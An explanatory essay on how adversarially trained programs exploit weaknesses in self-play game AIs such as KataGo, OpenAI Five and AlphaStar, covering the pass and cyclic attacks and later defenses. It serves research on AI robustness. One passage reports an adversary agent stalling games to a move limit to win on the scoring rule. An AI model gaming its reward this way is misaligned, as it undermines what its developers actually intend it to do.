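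Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. A player using an equilibrium strategy in these games has an exploitability of zero.

This guarantee applies only to the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest version still plays a single move and loses to whatever beats it. OpenAI's Dota agents used the latest version rather than an average. The guarantee also assumes that each version finds a true best response, but a neural network may find only a decent response. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, and getting close could take far more games than anyone can play.

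Nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, but it can still reply badly to some moves. In the two-move game, the second player can reply well to R only 70% of the time and still be in equilibrium, because the first player chooses L anyway. If the first player chooses R by mistake, they earn 0.9 on average instead of the 0 they would earn if the second player always replied well.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly through self-play, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. But they measured this with ratings from games against other programs, and such ratings cannot reveal a weakness that none of those programs exploits.

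### Does self-play have costs of its own?

Long games use more computing time than short ones. Designers save some of that time by ending games early when the outcome looks settled, much as people resign games they expect to lose.

Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero resign clearly lost games "to save computation". They set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games could still have been won, and checked this by playing 10% of games to the end. Resigning gave the program less practice at finishing won games against an opponent who refuses to give up. They also stopped every game after 722 moves, so the program could never learn a strategy that relied on dragging the game out for longer. A typical game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so this limit probably mattered little.

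KataGo plays its games to the end. Wu argues that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning and gives less biased training data. But if the losing side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns, KataGo starts searching less before each move. It also becomes less likely to save each position for training, with a probability as low as 10%.

Both rules rely on the program's own estimate of who is winning. If that estimate is confident but wrong, the position gets the same reduced attention as one that really is decided, so training is less likely to correct the mistake. This could well produce blind spots, but neither paper tests whether it did. KataGo also has well-known blind spots even though it finishes its games, so resignation can't be the whole explanation.

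Some ways of saving computation don't favor one kind of position over another. For example, KataGo uses a quick search on three turns out of four and doesn't train on those positions, but it picks the turns at random.

A small budget can also limit the number of games a system plays. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the subject, says that self-play achieves coverage partly by playing very many games. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce DeepMind's StarCraft training while generating games at 1/73 of DeepMind's speed. Its agents kept improving, but after five days they still used a narrow range of strategies. The match-up they played may have been part of the reason.

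### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

Several years before the attacks on KataGo, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that self-play could leave serious weaknesses. They attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, and the victim did not learn during that time.

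In one game, a two-legged runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker stopped it 86% of the time without standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, although it lost 78% against the normal blocker. The runner had been falling because it could see the adversary. If the adversary had simply been in the way, hiding its position should have made the runner do worse.

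Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless were unfamiliar to the runner, but they won less than 1% of games. So the runner generalized well to most odd behavior, and the attacker had to search for the particular positions that confused it. In a penalty shootout, though, random or motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

The attack did not always work well. In sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than a normal opponent against the other two victims. Attacks were also much less effective against four-legged robots, whose opponents had fewer joints to arrange in confusing ways.

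Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These won by tripping the runner, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do.

Human reluctance does not explain this, because the robots had no human records to copy. Lying on the ground is also a poor strategy against an opponent that keeps running.

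### OpenAI's Dota bots against the public

Strange strategies also beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots. The first bot, in 2017, played one against one and beat several top professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that people then played it more than 1,000 times at a public event, trying to win by any means. Some lured the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until dozens were following, and the bot's tower fell by attrition.

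OpenAI created another weakness by training the bot only with item combinations from an approved list. A professional player called Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand early. That combination was not on the list, so the bot had never faced it. OpenAI added it and trained the bot further.

OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side game Dota 2, trained for ten months without any human games. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat them. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether unusual strategies could beat it consistently.

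Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI's Dota 2 bot won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. This slightly overstates its strength, because people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Without those games, it won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, it won 458 games before its first loss. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams it played beat it.

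One team, however, beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. According to ONE Esports, the players avoided fights and attacked undefended buildings elsewhere on the map. They also blocked the soldiers that the bots needed to attack the team's base, and used invisibility to escape. Even if some people find these tactics tedious, that would not explain why OpenAI Five defended against them so badly. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. He also said more training could teach the bot about invisibility, but could not fix weaknesses in the parts that programmers had written by hand.

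The bot that beat the world champions was still far from perfect play. OpenAI trained a second version from scratch for two months, and it won over 98% of its games against the first.

### Training opponents to find weaknesses

DeepMind designed AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, with these problems in mind. A good strategy can look bad because the program hasn't practiced it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will do worse, so it goes back to ground units before it has learned to use aircraft well.

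AlphaStar's training used a league with three kinds of player:

- *Main agents* tried to beat everyone, and played more often against opponents that gave them trouble.
- *Main exploiters* played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The exploiters did not have to be good all-around players. DeepMind regularly reset them so that they would find new strategies. The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

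In smaller experiments, main agents trained without exploiters had an Elo rating of 1,540 (higher is stronger). Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The league's score on a measure of resistance to exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. In another experiment, an agent trained by naive self-play had a rating of 1,519 but won only 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, which is evidence of forgetting. Mixing in older opponents raised that win rate to 71%.

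AlphaStar also relied on human games, both to get started and to keep exploring different strategies. Without any human data, its rating was only 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0. This is the reverse of the original hypothesis, because human records filled gaps that self-play would have left, though those records may have gaps of their own.

The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official game server. Vinyals and colleagues did not test it against people who could play it repeatedly and study its weaknesses. One professional player reported still being able to spot some weaknesses.

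Researchers have kept working on training against varied opponents since these systems were built. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) found that attackers needed more training to beat an agent that had faced a diverse population, and that larger populations gave more protection. They tested only two fairly simple environments. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a specific goal, which made them much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. Some developers now train language models to attack and defend against each other in a similar way.

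## Why can a player who loses to amateurs beat a superhuman Go program?

KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any human player, whereas the simulated robots that fell over when they saw an opponent lying down were not especially good at their games. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained programs that beat it in most of their games but play Go about as well as a beginner. The *pass attack* exploits a difference between how people and computers end a game, and the *cyclic attack* exploits a mistake KataGo makes about ring-shaped groups of stones.

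### A few rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same color that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones. A group with two separate holes inside it is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

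A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under *area scoring*, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in a region that borders only their color. White also gets a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in these experiments.

Go games often end with dead stones, which their owner could not save, still on the board. According to the University of Alberta's notes on programming Go, people usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring, which saves them from making the capturing moves. Programs can't easily negotiate, so they keep playing until the dead stones are captured. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), which computes perfect play on small boards, uses the same approach and notes that it doesn't change the result. Under area scoring, a player who fills a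 point of their own territory swaps an empty point worth 1 for a stone worth 1. Dead stones therefore affect the result only if the game stops before anyone captures them.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed version of KataGo, whereas in self-play both sides learn. The adversary started as a small, randomly initialized network that needed about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's internals. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

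They also changed the search. A program like AlphaZero looks ahead as if its opponent chose moves the way it does, which is true in self-play. An adversary needs to predict KataGo's moves, including its mistakes, so on KataGo's turns the changed search picks a move at random using the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. On the adversary's turns, it works much as before.

Suppose a trap wins (a value of 1) if KataGo passes, but loses (−1) if KataGo defends. A search that assumes a sensible reply gives the trap a value near −1 and rejects it. If KataGo's network passes 90% of the time, a search that uses that network to predict the reply gives the trap a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

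This method predicts KataGo well only when KataGo plays without search. Another version runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, but that takes far more computation. If the adversary examines 600 positions before a move and KataGo examines 4,096, simulating KataGo fully could take about 2.5 million evaluations (600 × 4,096) for one move. Wang and colleagues used the version that needs less computation in training and in most of their tests.

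An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a later version. For the cyclic attack, they then gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

### The pass attack

The pass attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In that setting, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary that plays this attack took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

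In a game that Gleave and colleagues describe, the adversary plays Black and takes the bottom right corner, leaving KataGo the rest of the board. The adversary puts some stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture them, and then passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

Two human players would agree that Black's stray stones are dead and that White has won easily. The computer rules remove stones only from territory that would be safe even if the opponent could make any number of moves in a row. KataGo's area doesn't meet that standard, so the stray stones stay on the board. The empty points around them border both colors, so they count for neither player.

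Suppose each side has 50 stones on the board. Three of Black's are stray, and the other 47 wall off 40 empty points in a corner. The remaining 221 empty points form one region.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Players agree that the stray stones are dead | 47 + 40 = 87 | 50 + 3 + 221 + 6.5 = 280.5 |
| The stray stones stay on the board | 50 + 40 = 90 | 50 + 6.5 = 56.5 |

White loses by 33.5 points instead of winning by 193.5. White could have captured the three stones first at no cost.

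Wang and colleagues looked at 250 games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

Even a program that made random legal moves exposed the flaw, winning every game against an older KataGo network that played without search.

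A little search fixes the problem, because KataGo then checks what happens if its opponent also passes. *Pass attack*, the researchers' page of example games, puts the limit of the attack at around 8 visits per move. The adversary still won 88% of games at that level, but only by using the compute-intensive search that simulates KataGo exactly. At 16 visits, it won 8% of games.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own provably safe territory. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the pass attack. But the patch created a new weakness, because passing is the right move in standoffs where whoever moves first loses their stones.

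### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary found a much more serious flaw while examining only 600 positions per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the patch in the first two rows but not in the last two. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits, so the patch didn't cause the vulnerability. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits. At 10 million visits, one move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

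Training this adversary took substantial computation, 14% of the amount used for KataGo, mostly because KataGo searched so much in the later games. However, an earlier version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues analyze one game in which KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens badly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary starts building a small square of four stones that any good player would consider dead. KataGo's stones end up forming a ring around it. Elsewhere the adversary stays near the edges and lets KataGo take the center.

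Starting at move 74, the adversary takes more than 100 moves to surround the ring from the outside, using its "dead" stones inside to help. At any point before move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. The ring is then lost, although the game continues for another 109 moves.

In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. *Cyclic attack*, another page of example games, lists eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has little left if the trap fails.

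More search helps KataGo, but the adversary learned to set traps that take more moves to close. In games against a KataGo with less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 8.4 moves at 10 million visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the winning move in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

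### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary had never trained against them, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its opponents' moves.

A person adapted the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS Go server, a bot run by people outside the research team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

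Pelrine built a small inner group, got the program to surround it, surround­ed the resulting ring, and made the capture certain before the program reacted, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Fine Art. The attack spread easily, which suggests that it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on a quirk of KataGo alone.

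Both adversaries are bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the pass adversary overwhelmingly. The cyclic adversary then played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS in a month and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It was at some disadvantage because its search predicted that people would move as KataGo does, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

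These losses suggest that the cyclic strategy fails against people, but a more skilled player might carry it out better. The stronger evidence is that the strategy works only if the opponent ignores an obvious threat for dozens of moves, and someone who knows that a ring of stones can be captured will defend.

Playing well can make a program easier to trap. Partway through its training, the adversary used a cruder attack on large groups, and an early version of KataGo resisted it better than later versions did. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group, even though it recognized the danger no better than later versions did. A stronger player would use those moves to gain points elsewhere.

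### David Wu's explanation

Wang and colleagues report a hypothesis from David Wu, KataGo's author, about why the program misjudges rings. In most layers of KataGo's network, each point on the board receives information only from the points right next to it. To judge a large group, the network would have to pass a running count of liberties from stone to stone.

Counting a group's liberties by passing totals along its branches works if the group is shaped like a tree, with branches that never rejoin. In a ring, the count can return to where it started with no record of the liberties it already includes. Those liberties are then counted again, which makes a group in serious danger look very safe. For example, if a ring has 6 liberties, going around twice gives 12.

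A more careful method of counting would be harder to learn and would almost never help. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason come up in fewer than 0.1% of games. KataGo trained on about 57 million games, and 0.1% of those is about 57,000, so the network may have seen quite a few such rings. But there is little pressure to learn a better count when a simple one works in 99.9% of games.

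Self-play probably makes this worse, because the opponent also overestimates the ring's safety and so has no reason to spend 100 moves surrounding it.

The best evidence that the ring itself matters comes from small edits to the board. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in several positions by changing or moving a stone or two, without altering the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and edited boards very differently. Wu found the same pattern in other positions, including ones where the inner group stayed surrounded after the ring was broken. The adversary also wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which are big enough to build a large ring.

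Go programs have trouble with other patterns that stretch across the board. In a *ladder*, a tactic beginners learn early, one player chases a group diagonally, often for dozens of moves, and the outcome depends on which stones are at the far end. Programs like KataGo often misread ladders, so Wu added ordinary code that works them out for the network.

One complication is that KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from ordinary code, which helps it avoid overlooking captures of very large groups. If it still misjudges rings, the error may be about how many liberties a group can gain or keep during a fight, not how many it has now. Wu was more than 70% confident that the broad explanation was right, even if some details were wrong. The explanation also fits the improvement in KataGo's judgment of rings after its developers added such positions to training.

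### Did people avoid the cyclic attack because it was tedious?

Human reluctance can't have removed rings from KataGo's training data directly. Wu trained it from random play, with no human games.

There is also little sign that tedium kept people from finding the attack first. In the four games that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the programs resigned to Pelrine after between 199 and 237 moves, which is longer than a typical game but hardly exhausting. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. After they published the attack, other players soon used it, without larger prizes or tools to make it less tiring. This suggests that people hadn't known about the attack, rather than that they had found it too tedious. They had little reason to look for it, because giving away most of the board loses against a competent person.

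One position that Wang and colleagues built by hand tests whether a player can follow a simple rule repeatedly without a mistake. Black can win by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them, and connecting any other two when White plays elsewhere. A person can follow this rule to the end, but KataGo lost 40% of the time as Black against a copy of itself. The researchers suspect it lost so often because a single mistake loses the game. If Black had to make ten correct replies and got each one right 95% of the time, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. But the position looks nothing like a real game, and an opponent would struggle to reach it.

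### Did the habit of skipping captures reach KataGo?

The pass attack is closer to the original hypothesis because it involves leaving dead stones on the board, a habit that does save people effort. If KataGo had learned from games in which players did this, it might have learned to pass too early under rules that count those stones.

Some Go players made a similar argument when the results came out. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* argued that KataGo was playing by normal human rules and losing on a technicality. A post in *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, a thread on another forum, likewise describes this kind of problem as a mismatch and not exactly a bug.

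KataGo's documentation doesn't support the simplest version of this argument. According to its rules page, two passes under area scoring normally end the game, and KataGo scores the board without a stage for agreeing on dead stones. An option called "friendly passing" makes it pass more readily to suit human opponents, but the release notes for KataGo 1.8.1 exclude this option from the standard computer rules, and Wang and colleagues switched off all such features. One of them added in the LessWrong discussion that KataGo would have lost the example games under every version of area scoring it has supported.

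As an exception, Wu's self-play rules didn't require players to capture stones inside provably safe territory. The stray stones in the pass attack were not in such territory, but a network might not learn to distinguish provably safe territory from territory that is only very likely to be safe. A critic in the LessWrong discussion suggested that positions where the difference matters may have been too rare in training for the network to learn it.

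The human habit might also have entered KataGo's training through a different set of rules. KataGo also trains under *territory scoring*, the system used in Japan, in which players get points for empty territory but not for their stones. Players lose points by filling in their own territory, so people have a reason beyond tedium to leave dead stones alone. To imitate this, KataGo's rules add cleanup phases after the first two passes, when players can capture dead stones without losing points, so passing early is harmless in those games.

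Wu estimated that the rules used in the attack made up only a few percent of KataGo's training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rules that differ only in details that shouldn't matter here. The network receives the current rules as an input, but it may still pass early because it learned to do so in territory games. None of this research tests that possibility, but one could train a version of KataGo without territory scoring and see whether the pass attack still works.

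In the forum post *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, Wu recalls that the Go program Deep Zen learned to evaluate positions only under area scoring and then made mistakes in close games under Japanese rules. The developers' choice of rules caused this gap in its training, not anyone's reluctance to play a move.

Wang and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the pass attack, which is that its games look very different from those KataGo played against itself. Neural networks can learn to judge the positions in these games. Just before the end of the game, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about 2 points, while KataGo's was off by over 200.

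Players' habit of agreeing on which stones are dead better explains why nobody noticed the flaw, because the pass attack loses under human rules.

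## Does adding the missing cases to training close the gap?

If KataGo misjudges rings only because they are rare in its training games, training it on more rings should fix the problem. A commenter in the 2023 discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that extra training would remove. The commenter's other possibility was that KataGo might have so many errors that someone could always train another adversary, no matter how many errors the developers fixed.

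In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of adding the missing positions, as well as a different type of neural network. The extra examples largely stopped the attacks they came from, but new adversaries trained against each defended program beat every version, mostly by capturing rings arranged a little differently.

A defense should have a good chance of succeeding in Go, because an adversary can only make legal moves and Go programs already train to resist opponents who are trying to win. The researchers wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes an ordinary player could avoid, and that no adversary could learn to beat reliably with a little training.

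### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. The developers later added ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. David Wu had estimated that dangerous large rings come up in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so even the first batch must have nearly doubled the number of training games with such rings.

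The training taught KataGo to beat the original cyclic adversary, but adversaries can also learn. The table gives results for four KataGo networks, the first without ring training. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
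| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries had trained in different ways and for different lengths of time, so the rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat.

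In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% in 200 games, and the retrained cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. These results alone would suggest that adding examples works, but later results were less favorable.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the "big" adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It started from an existing cyclic adversary and needed 293 more GPU-days of training. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia V100. KataGo had used about 41,500 GPU-days by then. Counting the earlier adversaries it was built on, the big adversary took 9% as much compute to train as KataGo. It was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

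### A gift of two stones

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo adds a stone next to one that is nearly surrounded, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. Normally KataGo could capture that stone at once, but doing so here would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added its stone, and a rule called *superko* forbids repeating an earlier position. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

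A person would not offer the two stones, a sacrifice that would gain nothing even without the superko rule. The network also receives an input marking the moves superko forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the trap.

Wu's best guess is that KataGo fell for the trap anyway because it had overgeneralized from harmless cases. The same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, but usually after a different order of moves, which makes superko irrelevant and the shape harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions did not change. If Wu is right, a list of shapes missing from KataGo's training would not have revealed this weakness, because the shape was there and only the dangerous version of it was rare.

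Wu also found that older networks misjudged the positions, so the ring training probably did not create the flaw. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so search usually finds it, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo examines more than about 1,000 positions per move. But the December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 positions per move, so a 91% loss rate at 512 is a serious failure.

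Before it found the gift attack, this adversary learned a strategy closer to the tedious ones that people avoid. It dragged games out with long repetitive fights until they hit a limit of 900 moves, several times the length of a normal game, and the program scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary was stalling in positions that it would lose if play continued, and the long games were slowing down training. The researchers first counted these games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%, and then as worse than losses, which cut it to zero. The stalling may have worked only because of the move limit, but the researchers had practical reasons to discourage very long games, much as people do.

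### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Perhaps a few tenths of a percent was too small a dose. For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues made 18% of the training games direct contests with an adversary, and left the rest as self-play. They began with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. KataGo trains against the current adversary until its win rate stops improving.
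2. The adversary trains against the improved KataGo.

KataGo soon won over 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on. With at least 16 visits, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries too, so training against new ones didn't undo its earlier gains. But the ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary, including all the earlier ones it was built on, took 26% as much computation as training the defender.

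That adversary had the advantage of learning alongside the defender, so the researchers trained two more that had no access to the defender's intermediate versions. The first took less than 5% as much computation to train as the defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. It is called the *atari* adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, a Go term meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move.

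The atari adversary gets KataGo to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints". In this shape, two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner plays on the other, so the joint is normally unbreakable. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split a joint and KataGo makes the usual reply. That reply fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing any of several enemy stones instead.

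The second new attacker passes on its first few moves and then builds a different ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096 visits. It used 9% as much computation as the defender.

The two newcomers and the gift adversary searched slightly more than their opponents in the 512-visit games, but the extra search doesn't explain their success. With no search, the three still won between 13% and 29% of games.

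### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu attributed the original weakness partly to KataGo being a *convolutional* network, which mostly combines information from neighboring points. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from patches anywhere on the board. If convolution were the cause, a transformer should be able to avoid the weakness.

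Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it was just short of the best human players at 32,768 visits and slightly better than them at 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals. Yet a cyclic adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which amateurs beat easily and which had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

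The attack on the transformer took a lot of compute. Retraining the adversary used 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself, and the original adversary had already taken about 2,200. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the weakness exists than that a machine can easily exploit it. Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo without a computer's help, also beat the transformer that way when it played at 65,536 visits.

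The new adversary also did well against a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained in a similar way, so it was not exploiting a quirk of transformers. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer, at 512 visits, gave White an 80% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced that estimate to 2%. The board is only 11 points across, so distance can hardly be the difficulty.

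These results show that the weakness can occur without convolution. They do not rule out the other part of Wu's explanation, that training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better way of judging groups. A transformer can process the whole ring at once, but it still has to learn how to use that information.

The type of network may make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with a mixed network that included three transformer layers. Each played the original cyclic adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions where a ring had begun to form. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed network lost 24%. However, nobody retrained the adversary against the mixed network, and retrained adversaries defeated the other defenses, so 24% is probably close to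 a best case.

With convolution mostly ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves these positions unexplored. Ju and colleagues' experiment complicates this explanation, because both of their networks had learned from a million games between strong human players. Human games may have a similar gap, since competent players rarely let a big ring get captured. But networks this small might also lose some of the positions for reasons unrelated to that gap.

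### Why KataGo learns the variants but not the concept

A person sees the cyclic attacks as the same trick. The adversary's group inside the ring is weak, so the defender can capture it before the adversary captures the ring. Someone who knows how to beat one version almost certainly knows how to beat the others. An amateur can find the defense almost every time, but KataGo had to learn it again in each round.

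Wu points out that there are an enormous number of different ring fights. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and with or without a safe hole. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided, and every group involved has its own number of liberties. As a rough illustration, ten independent features with two options each would give 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of fight. An adversary that finds one kind that works repeats it and has little reason to look for others, so a defender that trains against that adversary encounters only a small share of the possible fights.

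Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but they come up often in self-play, and KataGo learns them reasonably well. What it learns there does not seem to carry over to rings. Wu thinks rings are too rare for the network to learn separately, which leaves many flaws, including in positions people find simple.

The added examples also do little to make a model learn the general rule. Once KataGo has learned to recognize the shape one adversary usually makes, it wins nearly all its games against that adversary, so it has few mistakes left to learn from. In the first of the nine rounds, KataGo's win rate at 300 visits leveled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 did not raise it. The next adversary then changed the inner group, for instance by making it very large, or small and diamond-shaped, though such changes hardly affect the correct reply.

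The adversaries won games against programs they had not trained against, which supports this account. The ninth adversary had never played the official KataGo network of December 2023, which had trained for a year on handwritten ring positions. It still won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Training on two quite different collections of ring examples had left some of the same gap.

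Adding examples can work well when the missing case is narrower. The transformer's one loss to a professional came after it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence in the corner. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until the developers added positions from the sequence to its training. They knew which sequence to add, and opponents can't vary it nearly as freely as they can vary a ring.

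So both of the commenter's possibilities were partly right. The gift attack behaved like a bug that extra training could remove, at least in the form the adversary used. The rings were more like the huge field of errors, though nearly all of those errors belong to one family.

### What the defenses achieved

The defenses are a large improvement for a user who can run KataGo at 4,096 visits. At that setting, neither new adversary won more than 5% of games against the version trained for nine rounds, whereas the original adversary beat the undefended KataGo in most games even at 10 million visits.

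It might not last, because progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. The atari adversary had stopped improving when the researchers gave up on it, but the ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the defender still had weaknesses. Extra search also helped less against the strongest adversaries than it does in games between copies of the same program.

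The defended programs were also harder for people to beat. Before the defenses, Pelrine had beaten a top-ranked KataGo bot almost every time. Against the defended programs, Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. Copying the retrained cyclic attack on the December 2023 network took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The big attack was easier, and Pelrine used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third try.

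Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, about one eighteenth as much. On average, a new attack took 568 GPU-days to develop and 31 to learn to stop. This is encouraging for a developer who sees each attack before it does any damage, but less so for one who has to spend the compute to discover the attacks or who learns of them by losing to them.

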